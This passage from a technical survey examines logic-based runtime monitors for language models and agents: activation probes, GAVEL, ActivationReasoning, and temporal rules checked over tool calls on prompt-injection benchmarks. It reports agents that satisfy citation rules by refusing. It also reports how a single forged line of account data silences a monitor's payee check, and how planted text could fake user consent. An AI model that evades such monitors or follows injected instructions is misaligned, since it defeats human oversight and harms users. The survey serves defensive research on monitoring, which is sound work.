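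For the formula "at step 2, the trace contains a string that solves the puzzle", the prefix after step 1 is bad exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A monitor that recognised every bad prefix could therefore determine whether each such puzzle has a solution, so no such monitor exists.

A variation on this formula, "the trace contains a solution to the puzzle infinitely often", shows that monitorability is also undecidable. If the puzzle has no solution, no trace satisfies the formula, so every prefix is bad and the formula is monitorable. If a solution exists, any prefix can continue with that solution at every step, which satisfies the formula, or with empty steps forever, which violates it. No prefix then determines the verdict, so the formula is not monitorable. An algorithm that decided monitorability would therefore again decide whether the puzzle has a solution. For propositional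 LTL, monitorability is decidable.

The difficulty doesn't depend on string puzzles, which wouldn't appear in a payment rule. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach also prove that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary formula in their logic is satisfiable. Their proof relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a first-order sentence has a finite model. They add that Chomicki found a closely related limit for constraints on databases, in a logic without function symbols.

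The consent rule is still easy to check, because a lookup in the stored table shows whether asks(x) → O consents(x) holds at the current step. Late alarms are harder to avoid. A more thorough check can always remove them from a propositional monitor, but no algorithm can do so for every first-order formula.

Bauer, Küster and Vegliach describe a sound but incomplete monitor that starts a separate child monitor for each value the quantifier covers at the current step. In tests on random traces of 100 steps, it stayed roughly the same size on one formula, while a progression-based monitor accumulated redundant copies of an obligation. On another formula both monitors grew, because the formula requires them to remember values. Bauer and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can recognise such formulas in advance.

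### Which person a concept belongs to

All of these monitors need facts such as consents(Ana), but a concept detector only gives a score for "consents", without identifying who consents. Suppose the model writes, "Ana has agreed, so Ben, please send $40." Detectors for consent, a payment request, Ana and Ben could all fire within a few tokens of each other, or even on the same token, because activations carry information about earlier text. The monitor would receive the same labels if Ben had agreed and the model were asking Ana to pay. Training a separate consent detector for each customer is hardly practical.

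A language model has to connect names with attributes too, or it could not answer questions about who agreed to what. Feng and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found through causal experiments that activations contain *binding* vectors, which mark the entity and the attribute that belong together. If the text states that Alice lives in Laos and Bob in Peru, the activations are roughly

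- Alice: f(Alice) + b(0)
- Laos: f(Laos) + b′(0)
- Bob: f(Bob) + b(1)
- Peru: f(Peru) + b′(1)

where f gives the meaning of the word, and b and b′ show which pair it is in. Exchanging the binding vectors of Alice and Bob makes the model answer as if Alice lived in Peru.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, use these vectors to recover complete facts. They studied Tulu-2-13b, a model with 13 billion parameters, on texts that each describe two people. Every person has a country, a job and a favourite food, so the method should return six facts, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy). It has three steps:

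1. Four probes read each token's activation at layer 20, one each for names, countries, jobs and foods. A probe has one direction for each possible value. It returns the value whose direction best matches the activation, or nothing if no match exceeds a threshold.
2. A similarity score measures how strongly two tokens are bound to each other.
3. For each country, job and food, the algorithm chooses the name with the highest similarity score.

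The similarity score was the hardest part to obtain. The researchers took a text with two facts and moved the binding vectors to their midpoints, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then added a small change x to one name's activation and y to its country's activation, with opposite changes for the other pair, and measured F(x, y), the average probability of the right answer. F is 0.5 when x and y are zero, and it rises when the two changes restore the binding. The matrix of second derivatives, H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF, therefore shows which directions work together. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough to capture the binding. The similarity of tokens s and t is

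d(s, t) = ZₛᵀUS²UᵀZₜ

where Zₛ and Zₜ are their activations at layer 15, the columns of U are the 50 directions, and S holds their strengths.

The researchers built the probes with simple template sentences and tested them on harder texts. For comparison, they asked the model about each person directly. "Overlap" in the table is the number of facts in both the returned and the correct set, divided by the number in at least one of them.

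| Text | All six facts right, probes | All six facts right, asking | Overlap, probes | Overlap, asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

When random directions replaced the 50 binding directions, the overlap on templates fell to 0.33. Attaching three of the six facts to the wrong person gives this value, since the two sets then share three of nine distinct facts. The word probes were still nearly perfect on these texts, so almost all of the loss came from binding.

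The probes are more accurate than asking the model when someone manipulates its answers. With the instruction "Always answer the opposite" in front of the stories, asking the model gave six correct facts in only 4% of cases, while the probes stayed at 55%. After the researchers trained the model to answer wrongly about Spanish texts, the overlap from asking fell to zero, but the probes still reached 0.68. A monitor that reads activations could therefore keep working when the model's own answers are unreliable.

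These results are far from a working consents(x) predicate. With three people in the text, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second from the third, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be too noisy for more than two people. They took all values from closed lists of 14 to 60 items. They also applied the method to complete input texts, whereas the payment rule needs a fact at each token of the model's own output. People can also consent without using any particular word, while countries and jobs usually appear as particular words.

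The 55% figure for stories would also be a poor basis for a rule that relies on records kept for a long time. If the monitor attached one consent to the wrong person, that person's name would stay in its table, and every later payment request to them would pass the check.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that probing for whole propositions cannot reveal ones that nobody anticipated, and says the compositional method addresses this "to some extent". *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used the layout of the text to handle binding. Its chemistry stories, unlike ordinary conversation, began by listing beakers in a fixed order, so the probe for the third beaker could average the activations of the eight tokens that introduced it.

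It seems safer for the monitor to extract each consent when it occurs and keep its own list of names than to read the full list from the latest activation, which may not contain it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-70B on texts describing operations on objects in up to seven boxes, and found that the final token's activation does not encode the contents of all the boxes.

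### A first-order language for image classifiers

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, built a first-order language over concepts in a neural network, but its variable avoids the binding problem. Their language, Con_spec, describes image classifiers. One of its rules is

predict(x, truck) → >(x, wheels, ears)

which means that whenever the classifier labels image x a truck, the concept "wheels" is stronger in x than the concept "ears". A model satisfies the rule if it holds for every image in a chosen set.

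The method measures the strength of a concept with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same vector space. It averages the vectors of several captions about wheels to get a direction for "wheels". A learned linear map with an offset, r, carries the classifier's internal vector for an image, f(x), into CLIP's space. The strength of "wheels" in the image is the cosine of the angle between r(f(x)) and the direction for "wheels". Comparing the strengths of two concepts avoids choosing a threshold for each one, which could be useful in rules for language models.

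However, x stands for a whole image, so Con_spec can express that an image contains wheels and a person, but not that the person is sitting on the thing with wheels. It also has no temporal operators. Later work on language models has not added a way to relate objects to each other, since the rules in ActivationReasoning are propositional.

### Tool calls come with arguments

Monitors get much better data from agents that use software tools. A call such as send_money(recipient = "Ben", amount = 40) contains the name in a labelled field, so the monitor doesn't need a probe to identify the recipient. Several recent systems check first-order rules over such calls.

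*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) lets quantifiers range over finite lists taken from the trace, such as all the files an agent has opened. The software substitutes each item into the formula and checks the results one by one. Before each tool call, it tests whether the call would definitely break a rule. It waits until the run ends to check rules that an unfinished trace cannot break, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". Blocking a bad call with a warning, but letting the agent repeat it, improved average compliance for five of seven models. Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 0.79 to 0.96. A stricter version that ended the run after repeated violations gave the worst results for four of the seven, because the agents had no chance to recover.

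A quantified formula can also be true for an unhelpful reason. One of their rules requires every file name or identifier in an answer to appear in some tool output. A refusal that mentions none satisfies this rule automatically. In the larger models, most of the improvement from a stricter prompt consisted of refusals.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. In one example, a shop's agent may open an order only if it has already looked up a user by email and that user owns the order. The second condition links the arguments of two calls, much as the consent rule links asks(x) to consents(x). Agent-C translates the rule into a logical formula and passes it to a solver. If the call would break the rule, Agent-C goes back and makes the model generate a different call.

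On a benchmark of shop and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed more tasks. Agent-C guarantees compliance only with the rules as written, so a rule that omits a dangerous tool offers no protection against it.

### First-order monitoring on AgentDojo and STAC

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well first-order temporal rules detect real attack traces. They replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks instead of running agents. In AgentDojo, outsiders hide instructions in emails and other data. In STAC, a chain of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. The researchers wrote five general rules with the same form as the consent rule. Each requires earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, disabling protection, moving money, sending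 data out, or changing a device or configuration.

| Recorded runs | Runs | Runs with an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o runs without an attack | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 71.8% |

MonPoly, its formally verified version VeriMon, DejaVu and the researchers' program all flagged 347 STAC chains. This agreement is good evidence that the tools evaluate the formula correctly, but the alarms are imprecise. With a false-alarm rate of 29.3%, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine if one run in 100 contained a successful attack. An alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and only at that call in another 17.7%.

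The temporal part of these rules had almost no effect on the results. AgentDojo runs contain a single user message, so the user can't approve anything later, and none of the runs contains an approval. The rule "every transfer needs an earlier approval" therefore flags every transfer, and a list of risky tool names would have given the same results. In τ-bench, a benchmark with longer conversations, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain permission from the user before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench has no attack labels, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks such a rule would catch.

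Rules that compare data across steps did better. One flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data:

∀x: G(transfer(x) → O known(x))

A second rule does the same for email recipients and the user's contacts.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking, any unapproved transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
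| Banking, transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office tasks, any unapproved sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office tasks, email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

GPT-4o had only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs. Across all the models in AgentDojo, the narrower rules removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs and 37 in 1,376 office runs.

This improvement depends on text that an attacker may be able to write. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line, formatted like real account data, that listed the attacker as a known payee or contact. It silenced the alarm in 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged office runs. They then changed the definition of known(x) so that a name counts only if it comes from the response to a lookup the agent itself made. The same attack then failed in every run, and detection and false-alarm rates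 stayed the same. An attacker who can forge a lookup or take over the tool could still get around the new definition.

A consents(x) predicate based on activations would have a similar weakness. An outsider could put "Ben: yes, I agree to pay" into a web page, and the model's activations would reflect that text. A safer design would also use the chat software's record of who sent each message, and count consent only when the detector fires on a message from Ben's own account. The monitor would need to identify the person from activations only for statements about other people, such as Ana writing that Ben has agreed.

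Detectors could also cover harms that tool names don't reveal. On R-Judge, a third collection of agent records, the five general rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the harm was in the meaning of the text, such as bad advice or a privacy leak.

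## Experiments with logical rules over language model activations

The tests on AgentDojo and STAC used recorded tool calls, which already contain the facts a monitor needs. GAVEL and ActivationReasoning instead apply logical rules to activations. GAVEL checks conversations for misuse, and ActivationReasoning was tested mostly on logic puzzles. Neither has temporal operators, but most of what they compute translates into past-time LTL, and the translation shows which rules they cannot express.

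### GAVEL's detectors

Rozenfeld and colleagues presented GAVEL at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They call its concepts *cognitive elements* and use 23 of them:

- seven instructions to the user, such as "click", "go somewhere" and "send or transfer"
- three tasks, which are creating content, building trust and writing database queries
- six behaviours, such as threatening someone or masquerading as human
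- seven topics, such as taxation, personal information and payment tools

For each concept, GPT-4.1 wrote short example texts. When the researchers ran the monitored model over these texts, the activations often had little to do with the intended concept. They got better results by instructing the model to think about the concept while revising the example, and recording the activations of the tokens it generated. Asking for a revision without naming the concept gave less accurate detectors. The test conversations did not contain the instruction, so the results below can't be explained by detectors learning to recognise the instruction instead of the behaviour.

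GAVEL joins the attention outputs from several of the model's middle and later layers into one long vector. These outputs carry information from earlier tokens. GAVEL detected 95.5% of misuse on average with these vectors, compared with 82.3% when Rozenfeld and colleagues used hidden states instead. The largest difference was for racist content, where detection rose from 31% to 100%.

The detector is a small recurrent network, which processes its input in order and keeps a running summary of it. It takes five tokens at a time and returns a separate probability for each concept. Training used 300 examples per concept, each labelled with only that concept.

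### Rules over a window

GAVEL applies a threshold to each probability and records which concepts have appeared anywhere in the last N tokens. Each rule is a Boolean formula over this record. In most of the experiments, the window covered the whole conversation. These are five of the nine rules:

| Misuse | The rule fires when the window contains |
| --- | --- |
| Phishing | creating content, and at least one of: telling the user to click, telling the user to provide something, personal information |
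| SQL injection, an attack on databases | writing a database query, and incorrect query syntax |
| Election propaganda | creating content, and electoral politics |
| Tax scam | a threat, and taxation |
| Romance scam | emotional engagement, and either trust building or masquerading as human, and either an instruction to the user or payment tools |

The rule language includes "not", but none of the nine rules uses it. When a rule fires, the software can stop the model, replace its output or steer its activations, but the experiments measured only detection.

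GAVEL can also give a rule a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. For a rule that requires several concepts, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities, so a single missing concept is enough to keep the score low. If two concepts have probability 0.9 and a third has 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.20, while the ordinary average is 0.60.

### Tests on nine kinds of misuse

For each of the nine categories, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations and 500 benign ones on closely related topics, and GPT-5 checked them. For example, the benign conversations for the racism category include questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups. Each conversation has 7 to 18 exchanges. The researchers used 50 of the misuse conversations in each category to set thresholds.

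Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with several safeguards, including a classifier that reads the same kind of activations but predicts the misuse category directly. The averages in the table come from their ICLR slides and cover the nine categories, with Mistral-7B as the monitored model. False alarms are the share of related benign conversations that each method flagged.

| Method | Input | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
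| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAVEL | activations | 0.99 | 96% | 0% |
| Classifier for misuse categories | activations | 0.97 | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | text | 0.87 | 93% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | text | 0.69 | 69% | 0% |
| Google's Perspective | text | 0.53 | 55% | 2% |

The comparison with the category classifier is the most relevant to logical rules, and it favours GAVEL, though less clearly than the averages suggest. More than half of the classifier's average false-alarm rate comes from one category, phishing, where it flagged 35% of the benign conversations. The classifier was trained only on 9,000 malicious dialogues, and it might have raised far fewer false alarms if it had also been trained on related benign ones.

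The text moderation services were at a disadvantage because they don't cover all nine categories. OpenAI's service was almost perfect on racist and anti-LGBTQ content but no better than chance on five other categories, including all three kinds of scam.

GPT-4 was a stronger competitor. When Rozenfeld and colleagues gave it rule definitions describing what to look for in each category, it detected about 94% of the misuse from the text alone, the same as GAVEL in that test. Its false-alarm rate averaged about 6%, compared with 1% for GAVEL. Without the definitions, GPT-4 raised almost no false alarms and still detected 92% of the misuse.

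The election category probably explains much of this difference. GPT-4 flagged 30% of the benign election conversations when given the rule definitions and none without them. The rule "creating content and electoral politics" literally covers a neutral article about an election, so GPT-4 may have applied it as written. GAVEL flagged only 1% of the same conversations, so its detectors may respond to something narrower than their names suggest, which would make the rules less transparent than they look.

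Activations had a clearer advantage in a test on medical advice, where the model had instructions to promote a particular service while appearing impartial. GAVEL detected 73% of these conversations with a 1% false-alarm rate, while GPT-4 detected 24% with a 0% false-alarm rate. GAVEL also held up better than GPT-4, on average, when users tried to disguise misuse.

### False alarms, transfer and cost

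GAVEL raised more false alarms than the category classifier on 1,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections. It flagged 8.8% of the UltraChat conversations and 0.8% of the DialogSum ones, while the classifier flagged 3% and 0%. UltraChat contains many writing requests, so the "creating content" condition may often be true there. The phishing rule would then fire on almost any mention of personal information.

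False-alarm rates on related benign conversations also vary between experiments. For online shopping scams, Rozenfeld and colleagues report 0% in the main comparison, 4% in the comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the comparison of attention outputs with hidden states. The near-zero average in the main table is therefore a good result for one configuration, but a new installation might not match it.

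The same rules and example texts worked with Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and a smaller Gemma model. A developer must still record activations and train a detector for each model, because activations differ between models. Detectors trained only on English texts also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, where GAVEL detected between 86% and 98% of misuse in four categories, with false-alarm rates of at most 2%.

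The researchers also built a tool that writes concepts, rules and training texts from a description of the misuse. On samples from three existing safety datasets, the tool's rules caught between 76% and 98% of the harmful texts. The researchers report no matching false-alarm rates, so it is hard to judge how precise these rules are.

GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds, less than 1%, to the average of 31.8 milliseconds that Mistral-7B took to generate a token. The detector needed about 150 MB of graphics memory. These measurements are strong evidence that a computer can run 23 detectors and a set of rules while a model writes. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* still described GAVEL as a research project when it reported on the presentation planned for Black Hat USA 2026, a security conference.

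### Windowed rules in past-time logic

"The concept appeared in the last N steps" is a "once" formula with a time limit. For a concept q, it is

O[0, N−1] q = q ∨ Y q ∨ Y Y q ∨ … , with up to N − 1 copies of Y

with Y false at step 1. When the window covers the whole conversation, the formula is simply O q. Each GAVEL rule is therefore a Boolean combination of "once" formulas. With one proposition for each concept, the phishing rule fires when

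O create ∧ (O click ∨ O provide ∨ O personal)

is true. The corresponding safety property is that this never happens:

G ¬(O create ∧ (O click ∨ O provide ∨ O personal))

Past-time recursion can check this formula with one stored bit per concept, or 23 bits for all of GAVEL's concepts. With a shorter window of N steps, the monitor must store how many steps ago each concept last appeared, counting no higher than N. For a window of 1,000 steps, that takes 10 bits per concept.

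ActivationReasoning also allows rules whose conclusions serve as premises in other rules. This doesn't change the translation, because any finite set of such rules over Boolean propositions can be expanded into Boolean formulas over the original concepts.

Now take a GAVEL-style rule with two concepts from the running example, h for posing as a human and p for asking for payment. With a whole-conversation window, the safety property is G ¬(O h ∧ O p). It is false exactly when both concepts occur somewhere in the trace, so it is equivalent to

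G ¬h ∨ G ¬p

This formula means that either the model never poses as a human or it never asks for payment. It does not relate the times of the two events.

### Reversing the order of events

Formula B, G(p → ¬O h), forbids payment requests at or after a pose. To compare it with the windowed rule, reverse steps 2 to 5 of the running example so that the payment request comes first:

| | Trace | Windowed rule first fires | B first fails |
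| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | {}, {h}, {h}, {}, {p}, {}, {c}, {} | step 5 | step 5 |
| Reordered | {}, {p}, {}, {h}, {h}, {}, {c}, {} | step 4 | never |

In the reordered conversation, the model might ask for a card payment as part of an ordinary sale and later claim to have grown up in Dublin. The claim is false, but the model did not use it to get the money. The windowed rule raises an alarm in both conversations, while B distinguishes them.

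A shorter window doesn't solve this problem, because the rule still fires when a pose and a payment request are fewer than N steps apart, in either order. If N is too small, the rule also misses a fraud in which the model spends a long time gaining the user's trust.

Adding "not" doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a Boolean rule over a single window, checked after each step, fired on exactly the traces that violate B. The trace {h}, {p} violates B. If the window covers two or more steps, it contains only a pose at step 1 and both concepts at step 2, so the rule must fire in one of these two situations.

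- If it fires when the window contains only a pose, it also fires on {h}, {}, which B allows.
- If it fires when the window contains both concepts, it also fires on {p}, {h}, which B allows.

A rule with a one-step window would have to fire on a pose alone or a payment request alone. B allows each of these, so no such rule is equivalent to B.

Rules with "not" can still express some requirements about order. The rule O h ∧ O p ∧ ¬O c, where c is an admission of being an AI, fires if the model has posed as a human and asked for payment before any admission. It doesn't fire if the admission comes between the pose and the request. But if the window is long enough, a single admission turns the rule off for the rest of the conversation. On the trace {h}, {c}, {h}, {p}, the model poses as a human, admits to being an AI, poses again and then asks for payment. The windowed rule doesn't fire, whereas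 the earlier formula G(p → ¬(¬c S h)) fails at step 4.

GAVEL could express B with a small change that gives each concept in a rule its own window. A developer could then use the whole conversation for the pose and only the current step for the payment request. The rule would fire when O h ∧ p is true, which is exactly when B is violated. The detectors could stay the same, although one step might be a group of five tokens, since GAVEL's network processes five at a time.

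None of the GAVEL experiments tests whether such a rule would be better. Given the same labels, every violation of B also triggers the windowed rule, so B can only remove alarms. In the romance scam category, the windowed rule already had a balanced accuracy of 100% in the main comparison, which left almost nothing to improve. A useful test would include benign conversations that contain the same concepts as the misuse conversations in a different order. Rozenfeld and colleagues chose benign conversations for their related topics, not for the order of their concepts. They list better windowing for long-term violations as future work.

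### Reasoning over sparse autoencoder features

Each detector in ActivationReasoning uses a single sparse autoencoder feature, a weighted sum of features or a small decision tree over features. A tree can capture combinations of features. For example, it can recognise hate speech when features for slurs and demeaning stereotypes are active but features for educational use are not.

When the score for a concept passes its threshold, the system treats the concept as true and applies rules by *forward chaining*. It adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are true, then repeats this until no rule adds anything new. In a question from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words, Alex is a "lempus", and the rules include

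lempus → vumpus → shumpus → impus → zumpus → not fast

Forward chaining adds one conclusion after another until it reaches "not fast". The question asks whether "Alex is not fast" is true, so the system must make the language model answer "True". It does this by steering, which in its simplest form changes the activation v to

v′ = v + α‖v‖ · d/‖d‖

where d is the direction for the concept "True" and α sets the strength. For Llama on this task α was 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as the activation. Helff and colleagues chose the directions for "True" and "False" by hand.

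ActivationReasoning (AR) was tested with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of puzzles. In Rail2Country, the model reads the colours of a train's cars and names the country whose flag has those colours. A harder version replaces some colours with comparisons such as "painted like a tomato". ProverQA uses more natural language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Llama | Llama with AR | Gemma | Gemma with AR | GPT-4o |
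| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrOntoQA, one step | 51.0 | 95.0 | 48.5 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 50.3 | 95.3 | 47.9 | 93.5 | 66.4 |
| Rail2Country, named colours | 41.0 | 74.7 | 35.3 | 93.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, comparisons | 29.7 | 62.7 | 25.7 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 70.8 | 25.8 | 69.6 | 46.4 |

ActivationReasoning's logic engine received the puzzle's rules in logical form, while the other models in the table had to extract them from text, so these gains don't show that the language models learned to reason better. With the rules supplied, the engine can do a five-step deduction as easily as a one-step deduction, which explains why accuracy stays flat as the number of steps grows. The remaining errors come from detecting the concepts and steering the answer.

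Helff and colleagues checked part of this by giving instruction-tuned versions of the small models the same structured rules as text. Llama still scored about 50% on PrOntoQA. But on Rail2Country, it got 91.3% right with named colours and 83.7% with comparisons when it reasoned step by step in ordinary text and the researchers combined four attempts. Both scores were well above its results with ActivationReasoning, but this approach took around 11 million tokens, compared with about 2,000 for ActivationReasoning.

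ActivationReasoning slows the model it runs on by a larger factor than GAVEL does. On Rail2Country with named colours, Llama alone took 0.11 seconds per question. With ActivationReasoning it took 0.37 seconds, about 3.5 times as long. A single attempt with step-by-step reasoning took 1.65 seconds. The answers in this task are very short, so the ratio may be lower for long replies. The researchers also had not fully optimised their software.

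The Rail2Country comparisons also show how much the results depend on the labelling function. Plain sparse autoencoder features detected none of the colours that the text described indirectly. ActivationReasoning's detectors detected 93% of them with Llama and 91% with Gemma, but with Gemma they identified "like a banana" as yellow only 12% of the time.

### The same colours in a different order

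Rail2Country also provides a second example of missing order. The Italian train is green, white and red, the Hungarian train is red, white and green, and the Bulgarian train is white, green and red. Helff and colleagues print their rules as

- green ∧ white ∧ red → Italy
- red ∧ white ∧ green → Hungary
- white ∧ green ∧ red → Bulgaria

In propositional logic, the order of the conditions doesn't matter, so every train with these three colours satisfies all three rules. Yet when the text named the colours, Gemma with ActivationReasoning identified all three countries correctly every time. The rules alone can't explain this result, so either the software uses positions that the printed rules leave out, or the language model uses the text to choose among the countries.

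Past-time LTL can state the order directly. By the end of the description, an Italian train satisfies

O(red ∧ Y O(white ∧ Y O green))

which means that red occurred at some point, white occurred before it, and green occurred before that white. Among the three trains, only the Italian one satisfies this formula, provided that each colour detector fires only at its own car. But a detector for green might also fire when the model reads about the next car, and the formula could then accept the wrong train.

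### Safety categories in BeaverTails

The safety experiment used BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harmful text. Helff and colleagues used 3,700 examples to build the concepts and about 3,000 to test them, with Llama 3.1 8B. Average balanced accuracy increased with more complex detectors:

| Concept representation | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Plain sparse autoencoder feature | 57.9% |
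| ActivationReasoning, one feature | 73.4% |
| ActivationReasoning, weighted sum of five features | 79.2% |
| ActivationReasoning, decision tree | 83.0% |

The experiment uses one rule per category, such as "terrorism → unsafe". Together, the rules are equivalent to a single "or" over the categories, so nearly all of the improvement must come from better detectors rather than from logic.

The results also vary by category. For terrorism, balanced accuracy rose from 52.2% with the plain feature to 86.0% with the decision tree. For misinformation about ethics, law and safety, it rose only from 50.7% to 62.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so a company could write a clear rule about misinformation and still lack a detector accurate enough to enforce it.

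### Averages over a sequence

ActivationReasoning can make a concept true in two ways. The first checks whether the concept passes its threshold at individual tokens. If "bridge" passes at token 15, the logic engine receives the proposition "bridge" without the position. Over a whole text, this is again the temporal operator "once", since the proposition is true if the concept passed its threshold at any token.

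The second averages a concept's scores over the sequence and compares the result with the threshold. Helff and colleagues use this for concepts such as sarcasm, which may be clear from a passage even though no single word reveals it. Plain LTL cannot express this average because its formulas receive only true or false labels, not the scores.

LTL cannot even express the simpler condition "at least half of the steps so far contain p". If the first n steps contain p, the condition still holds after n more steps without p but fails after n + 1. A monitor therefore has to distinguish every possible value of n, which requires infinitely many states, but the monitor automaton for any LTL formula has finitely many.

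*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, makes a similar point about rules on false-positive rates over a rolling window. Boolean past-time LTL has no numerical aggregation, so these rules need a finite encoding, a first-order logic with aggregation, or a language for computing over data streams.

A simple alternative is to compute the average in the labelling function. With s for the score at step t, the running mean is

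mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (sₜ − mₜ₋₁)/t

and a proposition can be true whenever mₜ is at least τ. The monitor stores two numbers per concept, the mean and the step count, and the temporal formula needs no arithmetic.

Averaging scores over tokens can hide a short event. Suppose a payment request lasts 10 tokens in a reply of 500, with a score of 1 during the request and 0 elsewhere. The mean at the end of the reply is 0.02, so any reasonable threshold would miss the request. A "once" formula would catch it at the request's first token. Averaging seems suitable for the general tone of a passage, but a rule about asking for money needs token-level labels.

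### Activations over time without temporal formulas

No system published by early December 2026 appears to evaluate temporal formulas over activation detectors. Several newer systems track activations over time, but they use numerical scores instead of logic.

*TrajGuard* (2026) tries to detect jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) while the model is generating its answer. It records hidden states for ordinary and malicious instructions and estimates a region for each. During generation, it scores each token by where its hidden state lies relative to the two regions. This produces a path that can move towards the malicious region as the answer develops.

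*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) predicts a reasoning model's final behaviour from its hidden states over the prompt and written reasoning. A small network transforms each hidden state into a new vector, and the method keeps the highest value so far in each position of that vector. This running maximum works much like the logical operator "once", because a value stays high after a single strong signal. Like "once", it doesn't record which of two signals came first.

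### Temporal formulas without activations

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later system with real temporal operators, but it monitors text rather than activations so that it can work on models whose internals are inaccessible. It defines 15 propositions about a conversation, such as whether the user has made a harmful request and whether the assistant has given detailed help. It combines these into ten forbidden patterns, four within one turn and six across neighbouring turns, and compiles them into automata. A pattern of the form F(a ∧ X b) matches when a occurs in one turn and b in the next, so unlike a GAVEL rule, it depends on order.

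The patterns use only "eventually" and "next". When a rule depends on an older event, SpecGuard uses a proposition that summarises the history, such as whether an earlier harmful objective is still active. Part of the temporal reasoning therefore happens in the labelling function and isn't visible in the formula.

*SoK* describes TemporalGuard as checking past-time LTL policies over the messages of a conversation. Like TRAC, the progression-based monitor from Alamdari and colleagues, TemporalGuard does not use the model's activations.

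*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) provides a useful design for testing the value of order. It presents ContrAgent, a monitor for tool calls, and constructs four traces in which every individual call is legitimate but the sequence breaks a rule:

1. An agent may give a refund only after a policy check.
2. Once a money-laundering check has taken place, the agent may not change the file.
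3. An agent may make at most two transfers.
4. After reading untrusted content, an agent needs a new confirmation before it sends anything.

ContrAgent caught all four violations and raised no false alarm on a compliant trace. A guard that checks each call separately misses all four by construction, but it is a weak baseline for activation monitoring because GAVEL already retains earlier concepts.

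A windowed Boolean rule with "not" could catch the first violation by firing when a refund has occurred and a check has not. The fourth rule's formula has the same form, so a similar windowed rule would work there. The second rule has the same form as B, which a single window cannot express, and the third requires counting, which is impossible from a record of only which concepts are present or absent. An experiment on activations would therefore need to compare temporal formulas with windowed rules on traces like the second and third. If the only baseline were a single-token detector, improvements that come from memory alone could look like benefits of temporal order.

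## Experiments with temporal formulas over text, confidence scores and embeddings

Several groups have tested temporal formulas on signals other than activations. TRAC and SpecGuard apply them to text, a study of model reasoning applies them to token probabilities, and Embedding Temporal Logic applies them to camera images from robots. With a different labelling function, the same formulas could run over activation detectors.

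### A language model as the labelling function

In TRAC, the progression-based monitor by Alamdari and colleagues, each step is one input to an agent and the agent's output. The labelling function can read the whole history up to that step, because a single output often contains only part of the information needed to check a rule. In the experiments, the labeller is a language model that reads an action and a proposition and decides whether the action satisfies the proposition. Progression then rewrites the formula using the propositions labelled true.

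Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labelling function is perfect, meaning that it never assigns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one. If TRAC then reports a violation, no continuation of the run can satisfy the formula, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation can violate it. The proof relies on the soundness of progression and does not cover labelling errors. If the labeller mistakes a joke for a pose, G(h → G ¬p) forbids every later payment request, and the next one triggers a false alarm that the monitor never withdraws.

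A variant of TRAC restores the original formula after each violation or satisfaction and continues monitoring. This limits the effect of a wrong label and lets an auditor count violations, but each reset also erases the monitor's record of earlier steps. Suppose a model poses as a human at step 2 and asks for payment at steps 5 and 8. With G(h → G ¬p), the variant raises an alarm at step 5 but not at step 8, because the reset erased the record of the pose. The past-time monitor for B would raise an alarm at both steps, since its bit for O h stays on.

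### TRAC against model judges

The researchers tested TRAC on logs from three simulated environments:

| Environment | Task | Examples of rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trucks, from a planning competition | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | Deliver package 2 before package 1; load package 1 at most once |
| TextWorld, a text game | Cook a meal | Examine each item in the step after taking it; take the knife only if you cut something within four steps |
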